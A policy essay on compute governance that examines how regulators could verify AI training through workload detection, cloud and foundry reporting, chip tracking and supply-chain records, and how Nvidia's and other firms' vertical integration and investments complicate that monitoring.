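The most often cited evidence that software can recognise AI training is a 95% accuracy rate on data from MIT's SuperCloud computing cluster. Heim and colleagues cite it as the accuracy of "distinguishing AI workloads", and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites it as the accuracy of identifying AI training, but the experiment tested neither of these.

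In *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques*, Weiss, McDonald and colleagues (2022) trained software to identify which kind of neural network a job involved, using readings such as power and temperature from 3,430 jobs. *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2022), which describes the data, makes clear that all the jobs were AI training. The jobs covered 26 variants of ten kinds of model, mostly for analysing images. The software therefore never had to distinguish training from a weather simulation or from a chatbot answering questions.

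The 95% figure may also be somewhat too high even for the task tested. A job that used several GPUs produced several recordings, and Weiss and colleagues seem to have split the recordings randomly between training and testing. If so, the software could have been tested on jobs it had partly seen in training. Heim and colleagues add that researchers ran most such jobs themselves under uniform conditions. They also note that even a 5% error rate may be too high if each false alarm goes to a regulator.

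More relevant evidence comes from *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, June 2026), which recorded 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia GPU. The runs included training, inference, scientific simulation, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. The paper's software used nine basic readings, taken once a second, to tell training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy. It caught 98.9% of training runs and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the other runs.

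Even these error rates would produce many false alarms if hidden training is rare. Suppose a cloud company checks 1,000 jobs, of which 10 are undeclared training runs. The software would probably catch all 10, but it would also flag

990 × 0.0306 ≈ 30

innocent jobs. Three out of four alarms would be false. A cloud company could look into 40 cases if it checked only its largest customers, but it shouldn't report a customer on the strength of the software alone.

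The software did worse when Rahman and Tajdari disguised the training, and much worse against the best disguises. They also used at most eight data-centre GPUs at a time, whereas a leading developer trains on tens of thousands. Large runs may be easier to recognise, because the traffic between machines gives further clues. But training methods are changing, and in reinforcement learning a model produces many answers and learns from the good ones, so part of the training run is inference.

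Nobody has shown that these results carry over to custom accelerators. Software trained on one Nvidia data-centre GPU was more than 90% accurate on others, but software trained on Nvidia's consumer GPUs was often less than 50% accurate on data-centre GPUs. A cloud company with TPUs or Trainium chips would probably have to train its own version. It has plenty of jobs to use as training data, and outside researchers can rent those chips to test the result, which they can't do with a chip that its owner doesn't rent out.

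Rahman and Tajdari also distinguish between a customer who rents a machine and a company that operates its own. The customer controls only the programs it runs, not the system underneath, so the cloud company can trust the readings from that system. A company that operates its own machine controls the software that reports the readings and could send a regulator false ones.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a sensor around the power cables of an Nvidia H200. From five-second recordings, they told training, inference and non-AI work apart with 97% accuracy. They then disguised training in four ways, which slowed it by 28% to 69%, and tested software on each disguise after it had learned from the others. The software caught three of the four at least 99% of the time, but often missed the fourth until they added a rule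 aimed at it.

The test covered only one GPU. A regulator would also need access to the building and probably a permanent presence there. A meter for the whole site would be less intrusive, but *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) points out that the power delivery equipment could filter out the regular pulse that reveals training.

### What American law has required

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, required reports from developers and from owners of large clusters whose machines were linked at more than 100 gigabits per second. It also required cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. If an American developer rented chips from a cloud company, the order didn't require that company to confirm the developer's report, so Heim and colleagues wanted to extend the cloud companies' reporting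 duty to American customers.

In early 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule to carry out the order's provision on foreign customers. American cloud companies and their foreign resellers would have had to verify the identity of every foreign customer, including those who had nothing to do with AI. Critics objected that the rule would do little to stop hackers and would harm privacy and American companies' competitiveness. The rule was still a proposal when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

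BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule*, from the same month, listed a new warning sign for cloud companies: a request to help train a restricted AI model for a company headquartered in certain countries. BIS promised a replacement when it stopped enforcing the rule, but more than a year later the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) noted that none had appeared.

Chinese companies that couldn't buy advanced chips could often rent them. To close this gap, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*. In June 2026, Congressmen Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced the Cloud Security Act, as Prokerala's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026) reports. Their bill would allow, but not require, cloud companies to report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department.

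In November 2026, the Commerce Department issued an interim rule limiting remote access from certain countries to advanced AI chips, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in Political Wire's *U.S. Moves to Limit Remote Access to Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Radar Digital's *US restricts remote access to AI chips and data centers* (2026) reports that some cloud services now need a licence. To apply these limits, cloud companies have to know who their customers are and where they come from.

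The cloud companies' duties under these measures all concern foreign customers, and the recent ones mainly concern China. None requires a cloud company to report what an American developer trains. If Anthropic stopped renting chips and built its own data centres, the government would therefore lose no reports it receives under these measures, but it could no longer ask a cloud company to report on Anthropic's training.

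### Who the customer is

If the government extended the checks to American developers, the value of those checks would depend on the developer's relationship with the data centre's owner.

| Arrangement | Example | Who is the customer? | What can the check examine? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renting from an unrelated cloud company | OpenAI and Oracle | The developer | A contract, bills and operating data from a separate company |
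| Renting from a competitor or shareholder | Anthropic and Amazon | The developer | The same records, from a company with a stake in the result |
| Developer inside the company that owns the cloud | Google DeepMind | Nobody, unless the rule counts internal use | Internal records of the company under scrutiny |
| Developer with its own data centres | SpaceX's xAI | Nobody | Only the developer's own records |

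Even an unrelated cloud company may hesitate to report its customer. Oracle, like Nvidia, would have little reason to risk losing OpenAI's business unless the law required it to report.

A cloud provider that owns shares in a developer has a further reason not to report it. Heim and colleagues warn that closely linked companies have "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting", because both gain when the developer makes rapid progress. A provider that competes with the developer may instead want to report it, since a regulator's intervention could slow its rival. Google competes with Anthropic and has also invested in it, so its incentives are mixed.

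When Google DeepMind uses Google's data centres, the identity check is trivial and there may be no customer in the legal sense. A rule that covered only sales of cloud services would therefore miss this use. Heim and colleagues proposed that the rules should also cover internal use. Google would then have to report DeepMind's computing. Its cloud staff could supply records of which chips DeepMind had used, but Google would in effect be reporting on itself.

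A developer with its own data centres may not even have a billing system that separates one user from another. SpaceX rents computing to Anthropic, so it could tell a regulator how many chip-hours Anthropic had used. But no second company has such a record of the computing SpaceX uses for its own xAI models.

Many developers also combine these arrangements. Anthropic rents from Amazon, Google, CoreWeave and SpaceX, and each provider sees only the computing power it supplies. Heim and Egan suggest that cloud companies could use cryptography to identify customers near the threshold that also rent heavily elsewhere, without sharing their full customer lists.

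### Owning the data centre and designing the chip

A developer that runs its models in its own data centres is not subject to a cloud provider's customer checks, whether or not it designs its own chips. Google does both, but a developer can do either without the other.

| | Developer rents computing | Developer owns the data centre |
|---|---|---|
| **Another company designed the chip** | Anthropic using Trainium in Amazon's cloud: a cloud check is possible | SpaceX using Nvidia GPUs: no cloud check, but Nvidia has sales records |
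| **The developer designed the chip** | OpenAI using Jalapeño at Microsoft: a cloud check is possible | Google using TPUs: no cloud check and no separate chip vendor |

When Microsoft starts running Jalapeño chips for OpenAI, as planned, it will know how many OpenAI is using and for how long, just as it does with Nvidia GPUs. Anthropic, by contrast, has bought complete TPU systems for its own data centres, so no cloud company will have a record of how it uses them, even though Anthropic didn't design the chips.

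Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025 suggest that in-house chips account for less than half of the computing that cloud providers' customer checks would miss. Google DeepMind, Meta's AI lab and SpaceX had access to 3.2 million H100-equivalents, mostly in their own companies' data centres, and at most 1.6 million of these were TPUs.

Chip design can still affect how well a cloud check works. Microsoft can measure the Jalapeño chip's peak speed, which it needs to convert chip-hours into operations. Readings of how busy each chip is are harder to trust, because OpenAI may supply the firmware that produces them. Microsoft would do better to rely on its own power meters and network equipment.

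How much the outside company knows about its customer also depends on what it does. If Microsoft buys the chips and runs them for OpenAI, Microsoft will have full billing and operating records. If OpenAI instead put its own chips in a rented building and ran them itself, the landlord might know only how much floor space and electricity OpenAI was using.

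## Chip vendors that build models

A regulator that checks OpenAI's or Anthropic's figures against Nvidia's sales records can't assume that Nvidia has no interest in the result. Nvidia owns shares in both companies, guarantees credit for data centres that will use its chips, and trains models of its own. These ties could affect what Nvidia is willing to report and what its customers are willing to tell it. So far, though, Nvidia seems to have resisted monitoring mainly to protect its chip sales, and would probably have done much the same if it had never trained a model.

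### Nvidia's models and investments

Nvidia's Nemotron language models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. Nemotron 3 Ultra, released in June 2026, has 550 billion parameters. In *엔비디아, '1조 파라미터' 네모트론4 AI 모델 개발*, 박 (2026) places it among the best American open models but behind the best Chinese ones, and adds that Nvidia isn't trying to overtake the closed models of OpenAI or Anthropic. BNN Bloomberg's *Nvidia building 1-trillion-parameter Nemotron 4 to rival open AI models* (2026) reports that employees expect the largest version of the next generation, Nemotron 4, to have at least a trillion parameters. On 1 December Nvidia announced that the first of these models, Nemotron 4 Super, would arrive in early 2027.

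Nvidia gives its models away and earns money from the chips that run them. In *英伟达开源战略升级*, 鲍 says that training Nemotron 4 will cost billions of dollars and explains why the spending could pay off. In the quarter to 26 April 2026, three direct customers accounted for 54% of Nvidia's revenue. A direct customer may be a server builder rather than the final user, but final demand is also concentrated, and several of the largest users are designing chips to replace Nvidia's. If thousands of companies ran their own versions of open models, a single custom accelerator would be unlikely to suit them all. Nvidia's official reason for releasing the models is that every company and country needs access to advanced open models.

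Nvidia also builds models, so a regulator might want to check it as a developer. It does some of its research on chips that it has sold to cloud companies and then rents back. At the end of January 2026, it had committed to spend about $27 billion on cloud services over several years. The cloud companies can count the hours Nvidia uses, as they can for any customer, but they also depend on Nvidia for chips. No buyer has a record of the chips Nvidia keeps for itself, and the same is true of the TPUs Google keeps.

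Nvidia's investments in other companies are much larger than its reported spending on models. It spent $58.1 billion on AI companies' stock in nine months, compared with $4.95 billion on other companies' shares in the same nine months a year earlier. Osmonbekov (2026) gives the main figures from Nvidia's November accounts and earnings call in *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies’ stock in 9 months*.

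| Financial tie | Amount | Who is on the other side |
|---|---|---|
| Shares bought in the nine months to 25 October 2026 | $58.1 billion | Mainly AI developers, companies that finance data centres, and other private companies |
| Future commitments to specialist AI cloud companies | $32 billion | Companies that buy Nvidia's chips and rent them out |
| Credit guarantees | $118 billion | $105 billion of this supports one data-centre project in Ohio |

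Nvidia has also promised OpenAI financial support. *Nvidia OpenAI backstop halved as 13F reveals its stakes* (Dina, 2026) reported in August that Nvidia had cut the promise from $250 billion to under $120 billion. Nvidia owns shares in SpaceX too. The analyst James Kisner told Osmonbekov that Nvidia was "double exposed" because a fall in AI spending would reduce both its chip sales and the value of its investments.

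Google, Amazon and Huawei also build models and supply accelerators to other companies. Google charges customers for its Gemini models, so it has more to gain directly from weakening a competing developer than Nvidia does.

### When it pays to withhold a chip

A vendor that builds models could refuse to sell chips to competing developers, or offer them worse terms. Economists call this input foreclosure. Suppose a vendor refuses to sell one chip to a competitor and loses a margin of $30,000. The competitor then loses the business that the chip would have served. If all that business moved to the vendor's own models, the vendor would earn $50,000. If only a share *d* moves, refusing the sale pays when

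50,000 × d > 30,000, so d > 60%

The vendor must therefore win more than 60% of the competitor's lost sales. The result changes a great deal with the circumstances:

| Circumstance | Margin lost on the chip | Gain if all the lost business moves | Share the vendor must win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | $30,000 | $50,000 | More than 60% |
| Vendor's model is free, so it earns only the margin on another chip | $30,000 | $30,000 | More than 100%, so it never pays |
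| Competitor replaces half the missing capacity elsewhere | $30,000 | $25,000 | More than 120%, so it never pays |
| Another customer buys the chip at the same price | $0 | $50,000 | Any share above zero |

The second case resembles Nvidia's position, because Nemotron is free. If a company stops paying OpenAI and runs Nemotron on a new Nvidia GPU, Nvidia gains about as much as it lost by refusing OpenAI the chip. The third case resembles OpenAI's position, because OpenAI can also buy from AMD and rent Amazon's chips. Nvidia's margin is also probably well above $30,000, which makes refusing a sale more expensive. At the market prices Matsuoka gives and Nvidia's gross margin of about 75%, it would be at least $43,000 on a Rubin accelerator.

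When chips are scarce, Nvidia can withhold them from a competitor and lose almost nothing, because it can sell them to someone else. It also doesn't have to refuse openly, because it can move the competitor further back in the delivery queue. Owning shares in OpenAI gives Nvidia a reason to keep OpenAI supplied, but also to favour it over developers in which Nvidia has no shares.

### What economists disagree about

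In the 1970s, Robert Bork, Richard Posner and other members of the Chicago school of antitrust argued that a monopolist usually has no reason to cut off a competitor that buys its input. The market for the final product can yield only one monopoly profit, and the monopolist can collect it through the price of the input. By this reasoning, if a competing developer makes a better model, a chip vendor earns more by selling that developer chips at a higher price. Integration can also lower prices, because the chip vendor and the developer no longer each add a markup.

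Two papers published in 1990 showed how foreclosure could still pay. In *Equilibrium Vertical Foreclosure*, Janusz Ordover, Garth Saloner and Steven Salop modelled two suppliers and two customers that compete with each other. In terms of AI, the argument runs as follows:

1. One chip company merges with one developer and stops competing to supply the other developer.
2. The remaining chip company can now charge the independent developer more.
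3. The independent developer raises its own prices to cover the cost.
4. The merged company can then raise its prices too, or win customers from the independent developer.

The independent developer could respond by merging with the remaining chip company. To prevent this, the merged company may have to keep offering chips at a price high enough to hurt the independent developer but low enough that a second merger isn't worthwhile. The Chicago argument doesn't settle this case, because the two chip companies compete and neither has a monopoly profit to collect before the merger.

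Critics, including Oliver Hart and Jean Tirole, objected to the first step. Once the remaining chip company has raised its price, the merged company could make money by undercutting it slightly. Its promise to stay out of the market therefore isn't credible unless something binds it. Nvidia could hardly make such a promise publicly without attracting antitrust regulators.

*Vertical Integration and Market Foreclosure* (Hart and Tirole, 1990) covers several cases, including a monopoly supplier that sells through secret contracts. The double-margin example can be extended to two competing developers, with chips still costing 20 to make and a price of 100 − Q. The most profitable outcome is still 40 units at a price of 60. Each developer then buys 20 chips and takes in 1,200, and the supplier can charge them 1,200 each and earn 1,600 after production costs.

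But once the first developer has signed, the supplier can secretly sell the second developer 30 chips instead of 20. The price to customers then falls to 50. The supplier and the second developer together make 900 from their deal, up from 800. The first developer takes in only 1,000 for chips that cost it 1,200. Developers who expect this won't pay 1,200. In the model, each instead buys about 27 chips, customers pay about 47, and total profit falls to about 1,422. If the supplier merges with one developer and stops supplying the other, it gets the full 1,600, and customers pay 60 again.

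*A Primer on Foreclosure* (Patrick Rey and Tirole, 2007) explains how this answers the Chicago school. Without integrating, the monopolist can collect the full monopoly profit only if its customers believe that it won't undermine them with later sales. Integration makes this believable, because extra sales to a competitor would then hurt the monopolist's own developer. The result depends on the contracts being secret, so a regulator that collects data on chip sales should keep the figures for individual customers confidential. Publishing them could help a dominant vendor restrict supply.

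The theories don't settle whether Nvidia would withhold chips, because that depends on margins and alternatives that change from year to year. Nvidia doesn't have a complete monopoly, and custom accelerators already accounted for about a quarter of AI computing power at the end of 2025. Because Nvidia gives its models away, it would also gain less from withholding chips from rivals than the merged companies in the theories would. Google's sales of TPUs fit the theories better, although Google has so far chosen to sell chips to Anthropic rather than withhold them.

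American antitrust law would prohibit only a fairly crude refusal to sell chips to a competitor. Slawson's *Monopolization in Generative AI Market* describes a three-part test from a case against Facebook. The company must have dealt with the competitor before, it must still sell the same product to similar customers, and its decision to stop must suggest a willingness to give up short-term profit to harm competition. Courts have interpreted the third part so strictly that almost any other conceivable reason for stopping can defeat a claim. A vendor that needed scarce chips for its own research would have such a reason.

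Slawson suggests checking whether a company keeps using computing power on a model that has stopped improving when it could have sold that computing power profitably. A register of large chip holdings, set up to monitor AI development, would show competition authorities where the chips went, but they would also need to know how well the resulting models performed.

### The attempt to buy Arm

Regulators have already considered what Nvidia might do if it owned a supplier that its competitors depended on. In September 2020, Nvidia agreed to buy Arm, a British company that licenses processor designs, from the Japanese investor SoftBank for about $40 billion. Many of Arm's customers competed with Nvidia.

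According to Belfield's *Compute and Antitrust* (2023), the European Commission had three concerns about Nvidia's proposed acquisition of Arm. Nvidia might restrict or degrade competitors' access to Arm's designs. It might redirect Arm's research towards products that were profitable for Nvidia. And Arm's customers might stop sharing commercially sensitive information, because it would now reach a competitor. Customers who feared misuse might withhold information even if Nvidia never misused it, and Arm would then know less about what they needed.

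When Nvidia tried to buy Arm, it offered to keep Arm as a neutral supplier. The European Commission considered the commitments inadequate and opened an in-depth investigation in October 2021. Britain's competition authority also opposed the deal, and the US Federal Trade Commission sued to stop it that December. Nvidia gave up in February 2022. The case is good evidence of what regulators feared, but it doesn't show whether Nvidia would have kept its promises, because the merger never happened.

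Belfield notes that competition authorities generally dislike promises about future behaviour because somebody has to keep checking them. Nvidia's planned purchase of Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, raises the same difficulty again. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Huang (2026) announced in September that Nvidia would buy it for $12.93 billion. More than 18 million people use the site, which hosts over 3 million models, many from competitors of Nvidia's Nemotron. Huang promised that it would remain open to every model builder and wouldn't require anyone to use Nvidia's chips.

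The US Justice Department is asking whether buying Hugging Face would let Nvidia control an important distribution point for AI (Stan, 2026, *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*). The department has also been investigating Nvidia's broader practices for years, according to *Nvidia under probe by US justice officials over Hugging Face acquisition* (Hess, 2026). The OECD warns that some strategic partnerships fall below the thresholds for notifying a merger, so authorities may find investments harder to review than acquisitions like this one.

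### Nvidia as a monitor of its customers

Monitoring features in chips could give Nvidia the kind of information that Arm's customers didn't want Arm to have. A location check shows roughly where a chip is, which Nvidia may already know from its deliveries. But a record of operations could show when a developer started a large training run, how much computation it used and how much capacity was left for customers. Mistral or another maker of open models would have good reason to keep that information from Nvidia, whose Nemotron models compete with theirs.

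Nvidia's investments make voluntary reporting even less likely to work with it than with an ordinary supplier. Suppose Nvidia's records showed that OpenAI had more chips than it had reported to a regulator. Any vendor might keep quiet for fear of losing orders. But if the regulator responded by delaying OpenAI's next model, Nvidia's shares in OpenAI could also lose value, and any guarantees Nvidia had given would become riskier.

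Investors and guarantors learn things that an ordinary supplier doesn't. Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive in November, told analysts that before financing a customer's data centre, Nvidia would look "very deeply" at the company's strength and plans. Nvidia may therefore know things its invoices don't show, such as when a data centre will open and how many chips it will hold. Its financial ties to customers make it less willing to volunteer documents containing this information, but a regulator with the power to demand them could benefit from those ties.

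Nvidia could also gain from how an industry standard is written. Verfassungsblog's *Compute and Antitrust* (2022) warns that a badly designed agreement between companies on hardware security features could exclude new entrants. If a monitoring standard required features that Nvidia already had, OpenAI and other new chip designers would have to pay to add them before they could compete. A standard could avoid this, but a regulator would be unwise to let the largest vendor write it alone.

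### The dispute over tracking chips

The longest public argument over monitoring concerns the Chip Security Act, which would require checks on where exported chips are. Before the bill was introduced that May, Representative Bill Foster, a physicist who has designed chips, told Reuters that Nvidia's products already contained much of the necessary technology. Independent experts Reuters interviewed agreed. Jensen Huang said in May 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill. Huang had changed his view by the time he testified to the Senate in December 2026.

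In July 2025, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, and other trade bodies asked Congress to reconsider tracking requirements they called "burdensome". Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that they wanted a full review of technical feasibility first. In March 2026, the association called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

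In November 2026, Foster gave a very different account of Nvidia's private view. According to Newsroom America, Foster said that when technical safeguards came up, the company's representatives responded, "yeah, of course we can do this". They never put this in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond when MIT Technology Review asked about it. Foster supports the bill, so this is one interested participant's account.

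Other evidence supports Foster on the technology. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which also campaigns for the bill, quotes Nvidia calling software-based location checks "technically feasible to develop". This is hard to reconcile with press reports that Nvidia had never publicly confirmed that the technology existed, unless those reports meant a finished system. The Foundation for American Innovation says a small team of software engineers built a working prototype on an H100 in a few weeks.

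A prototype doesn't prove that the checks would work reliably on millions of chips in many countries, and the trade associations wanted proof at that scale before Congress acted. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies that this demand is circular, because nobody can test a system worldwide before deploying it worldwide. Congress could require the checks in stages, starting with the countries where smuggling is most likely. That would answer the objection about testing, but not the objection that the checks would put off customers.

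Meanwhile, Nvidia had been developing its own tracking software. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, which lets customers monitor the performance of their chips across several data centres and can indicate which country the chips are in. Nvidia confirmed this to Reuters but wouldn't elaborate on whether the software could prevent smuggling. Installing it was optional until Nvidia made it compulsory for specialist AI cloud companies abroad.

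Nvidia's decision to require Fleet Intelligence weakens the claim that monitoring at scale is infeasible. But the software covers only some of Nvidia's customers, and Nvidia can change the terms. It is also unclear how well Fleet Intelligence would withstand tampering by an owner. Foster wants to go much further and plans to propose requiring advanced GPUs to have an operating licence, which a system would verify before the chip could connect.

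### Does the conflict come from models or from chip sales?

Building models is probably not the main reason Nvidia resisted the tracking rules. The Semiconductor Industry Association opposed them too, and it represents many chip companies without important models. Nvidia's reported argument also doesn't involve its Nemotron models. According to Transformer, Nvidia sees tracking as a question of trust, because foreign customers who suspect that American chips are being used to monitor them may buy elsewhere.

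The amounts involved also suggest that chip sales matter most. Nvidia reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the three months to October 2026. Losing 1% of those sales would cut revenue by about $1.1 billion each quarter, or roughly $0.8 billion after production costs, while the servers for a location-checking network would cost less than $1 million over several years. A fall in demand could also leave Nvidia with parts it had to pay for but couldn't use. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) puts its commitments to buy from suppliers at $390 billion, up from $279 billion.

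Google depends far more on its models than Nvidia does, yet it reportedly tracks the location of its own accelerators. It doesn't risk losing customers by tracking chips in its own buildings. The practice therefore doesn't show whether Google would accept a rule requiring it to report to a government or to track the TPUs it sells to others.

| Nvidia's interest | Possible effect on monitoring | Would it remain if Nvidia stopped building models? |
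|---|---|---|
| Selling chips | Opposes rules that might put off foreign customers, and hesitates to report large ones | Yes |
| Shares and guarantees | Loses money if a regulator restricts a developer it has backed | Yes |
| Competition from custom accelerators | Customers fear revealing how quickly they are replacing Nvidia's chips | Yes |
| Competition between models | Customers fear revealing the size and timing of their training runs | Mostly no |

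Even the last conflict would partly remain, because Nvidia would still own shares in some of its customers' competitors. Anthropic might worry that information about its training would reach OpenAI through Nvidia, a shareholder in both. Nvidia would have a commercial reason to prevent such leaks, since it sells to both, but as in the Arm case, suspicion alone could make a customer withhold data.

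Nvidia's work on models explains little of its opposition to location checks, but it could become a serious obstacle to counting the operations that chips perform. That obstacle is already larger for Google, which supplies Anthropic with chips and competes with it for paying customers.

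## Who can still observe an integrated developer

OpenAI designed the core of Jalapeño itself, but it can't produce the chip without TSMC, Broadcom and a memory maker, and it can't run it without electricity. Concerns about integration need to account for these dependencies. A developer that stops buying from Nvidia removes one outside company from its supply chain but still depends on several others, which keep records for their own purposes.

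These companies know a good deal about how many chips a developer has, but few have to report this to a government, and almost none can find out what the chips are computing.

| Outsider | What it knows | Whom it must tell | What it can't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundry | How many wafers it made, on which process, and who ordered them | The US government, for some designers | Who ends up using the chips, and for what |
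| Design partner | The design, the delivery dates, and the number of chips it supplies | Investors, in totals | What the developer runs on the chips |
| Memory maker | How much memory a customer ordered, months ahead | Investors, in totals | How many accelerators the customer completes |
| Packaging firm | The number of finished chips and roughly how many transistors each has | The foundry, if a licence depends on it | Where the chips go after delivery |
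| Data-centre operator | The building and its power use, and chip-hours if it rents out the chips | Planning authorities; the US government in some cases that involve foreign customers | The developer's code and data |
| Electricity company | How much power the site can draw and does draw | Utility regulators | Which chips are inside |

### How a foundry can miss what it is making

In October 2024, researchers at TechInsights, a company that takes chips apart, found that TSMC had made a key part of Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C accelerators, although Huawei had been under a strict American export ban since 2020. The chairman of the House Select Committee on China (2026) recounted the case in a letter to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Sophgo, a Chinese design company, had ordered the wafers as if for its own products, but they went to Huawei. TSMC made about $500 million worth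 of them, enough for millions of dies in 2023 and 2024, and now faces a possible penalty of $1 billion. Sophgo denied doing business with Huawei.

TSMC knew how many wafers it had made and on which process, but not who would end up with the chips. An American developer that orders its own accelerator usually has no reason to use another company's name, so an AI regulator would mostly want a foundry to report the quantity ordered. A law capping the number of chips a developer may own could give developers a reason to hide their identity.

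Outsiders uncovered the diversion by opening up Huawei's products. Nobody can do this with an accelerator that never leaves the developer's own data centres.

### The American foundry rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had already told foundries to be suspicious of any product with high-bandwidth memory and more than 50 billion transistors. Its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a rule issued three months after the Huawei discovery, explains why this wasn't enough. Chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the performance limit. A customer could order dies just under the limit and have a packaging firm combine them into a more powerful product. Contracts could forbid the foundry from examining the design file, and even a foundry that read the file might not be able to tell how fast the chip would be. WilmerHale's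 *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* (2025) adds that BIS thought some designers had misrepresented their chips' capabilities and intended uses.

The rule therefore starts from facts that the manufacturers can check themselves:

1. The foundry looks at its own manufacturing process. If it makes a logic chip on a 16- or 14-nanometre process or a finer one, it must presume that the chip is a restricted accelerator for data centres, which would need a licence to go anywhere in the world.
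2. The foundry can set the presumption aside if BIS has approved the designer. It can also do so for an "authorised" designer, which must have its headquarters in Taiwan or one of a group of mostly allied countries, have no parent in China or another embargoed country, and agree to supply information for BIS.
3. For other designers, somebody has to count transistors. The foundry can do this if it packages the chip itself. Otherwise one of 24 approved packaging firms can attest that the finished product stays under the limit, normally 30 billion.
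4. Every quarter, the foundry reports to BIS on the authorised designers whose restricted chips it makes. It gives each designer's name, the results of a background check, the product names and the quantity sold.

A large accelerator such as the H100, with 80 billion transistors, has too many to pass the transistor test. The foundry therefore needs a licence unless the chip's designer is approved or authorised.

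The quarterly report is close to what an AI regulator would want, since it gives the number of chips by designer and comes from a company that isn't the developer. But it leaves out the developers that matter most, because foundries don't have to report on approved designers, and BIS's first list of 33 included Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Tesla. BIS chose companies with a good record of obeying export law, which is sensible if the aim is to keep chips out of China, but a company with such a record could still understate its computing power to a regulator at home. BIS did reserve the right to require reports on an approved designer that raised a national-security concern.

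OpenAI wasn't on that first list, but Broadcom was. TSMC should be reporting how many Jalapeño chips it sells if OpenAI counts as the chip's authorised designer, but it doesn't have to if Broadcom counts as the designer. The reports also cover only exports, reexports and transfers within a foreign country. A chip shipped directly from Taiwan to Texas is arguably none of these, although handing a die to a packaging firm in Taiwan might count as a transfer.

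### The rule in 2026

The quarterly reports will cover fewer designers over time, because each designer that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) approves drops out of them. BIS originally planned that from 13 April 2026 a designer would count as authorised only if it had applied for approval, and then only for 180 days. *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved that date to 31 December, and BIS predicted that the extra time would lead to 20 more approved designers. A designer that applies on the last day can stay authorised until the end of June 2027.

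For more than a year, it was unclear whether the rule still had legal force, because the worldwide licence requirement behind it came from the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS was not enforcing. The House Select Committee on China believed that TSMC and other foundries were still complying, but worried that one of them might use the uncertainty as an excuse to stop. In August 2026, the committee asked BIS to settle the question.

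In November, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Morrison Foerster confirms that the presumption about advanced chips survived, but it is now harder to overcome. *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026) explains that designers can no longer rely on the transistor count if they or their parent company are based in China, Russia, Singapore, Malaysia or certain other countries. BIS wanted to stop Chinese-owned companies in Southeast Asia from dividing an accelerator into dies small enough to pass.

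The effect on Chinese chip designers was immediate. Samsung and TSMC told Chinese customers that they would stop some shipments until the United States granted licences, according to a Financial Times report summarised by 박 (2026) in *美 수출통제 강화에 삼성·TSMC, 중국행 첨단 칩 일부 출하 중단*. The report named ByteDance and Baidu's chip business, Kunlun, as Samsung customers, but the number of chips involved was unclear. Phone chips may also be delayed. The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026) predicted that most Chinese designers would fall back on much older 28- and 40-nanometre processes.

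Baidu is an integrated developer, yet American officials could interrupt its chip supply without help from a chip vendor. Interrupting it did not show them how many Kunlun chips Baidu already had.

### Design partners, memory makers and packaging firms

Broadcom is probably the best source outside OpenAI for a regulator that wants to know Jalapeño's peak speed or how many of the chips exist. A design partner knows the finished design, the number of chips it has delivered and the timetable for the next generation. Investors learn much less, because American accounting rules require a company to disclose when one customer provides 10% or more of its revenue, but not to name the customer.

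Broadcom has little reason to volunteer more information, given its agreement with OpenAI for 10 gigawatts of accelerators. It is also the outside company a developer could most easily do without. OpenAI could hire more engineers and take over Broadcom's part of the design, but hiring would not give it a leading-edge foundry within a year or two.

Memory makers learn about a developer's plans early. The Korean report that Samsung would supply up to 800 million gigabits of memory for OpenAI's chip in the second half of 2026 shows how much one order can reveal. That is 100 million gigabytes. If each chip used 250 gigabytes, the order would be enough for

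100,000,000 ÷ 250 = 400,000 chips

Yet OpenAI expected to have few Jalapeño systems running by the end of 2026. The actual order may have been far below the maximum, the memory may go into storage, or the newspaper may have been wrong. A memory order is useful as an upper limit on the number of chips a developer can complete with that memory, but it doesn't show the actual number. If a design partner places the order, the memory maker may not know the final customer. A few accelerators, such as those from Cerebras, keep their memory on the main chip and don't need high-bandwidth memory.

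Packaging firms have the most accurate count of finished accelerators, because most faulty dies are removed before packaging. But TSMC packages many of the accelerators it makes, so its packaging records can't provide an independent check on its wafer records. Records from a separate packaging company, such as Amkor or ASE, could provide that check.

### Power, permits and pictures

A developer can keep its chip design secret much more easily than it can hide a 100-megawatt data center, which needs permits, a grid connection or generators, and cooling equipment that is usually visible in satellite images.

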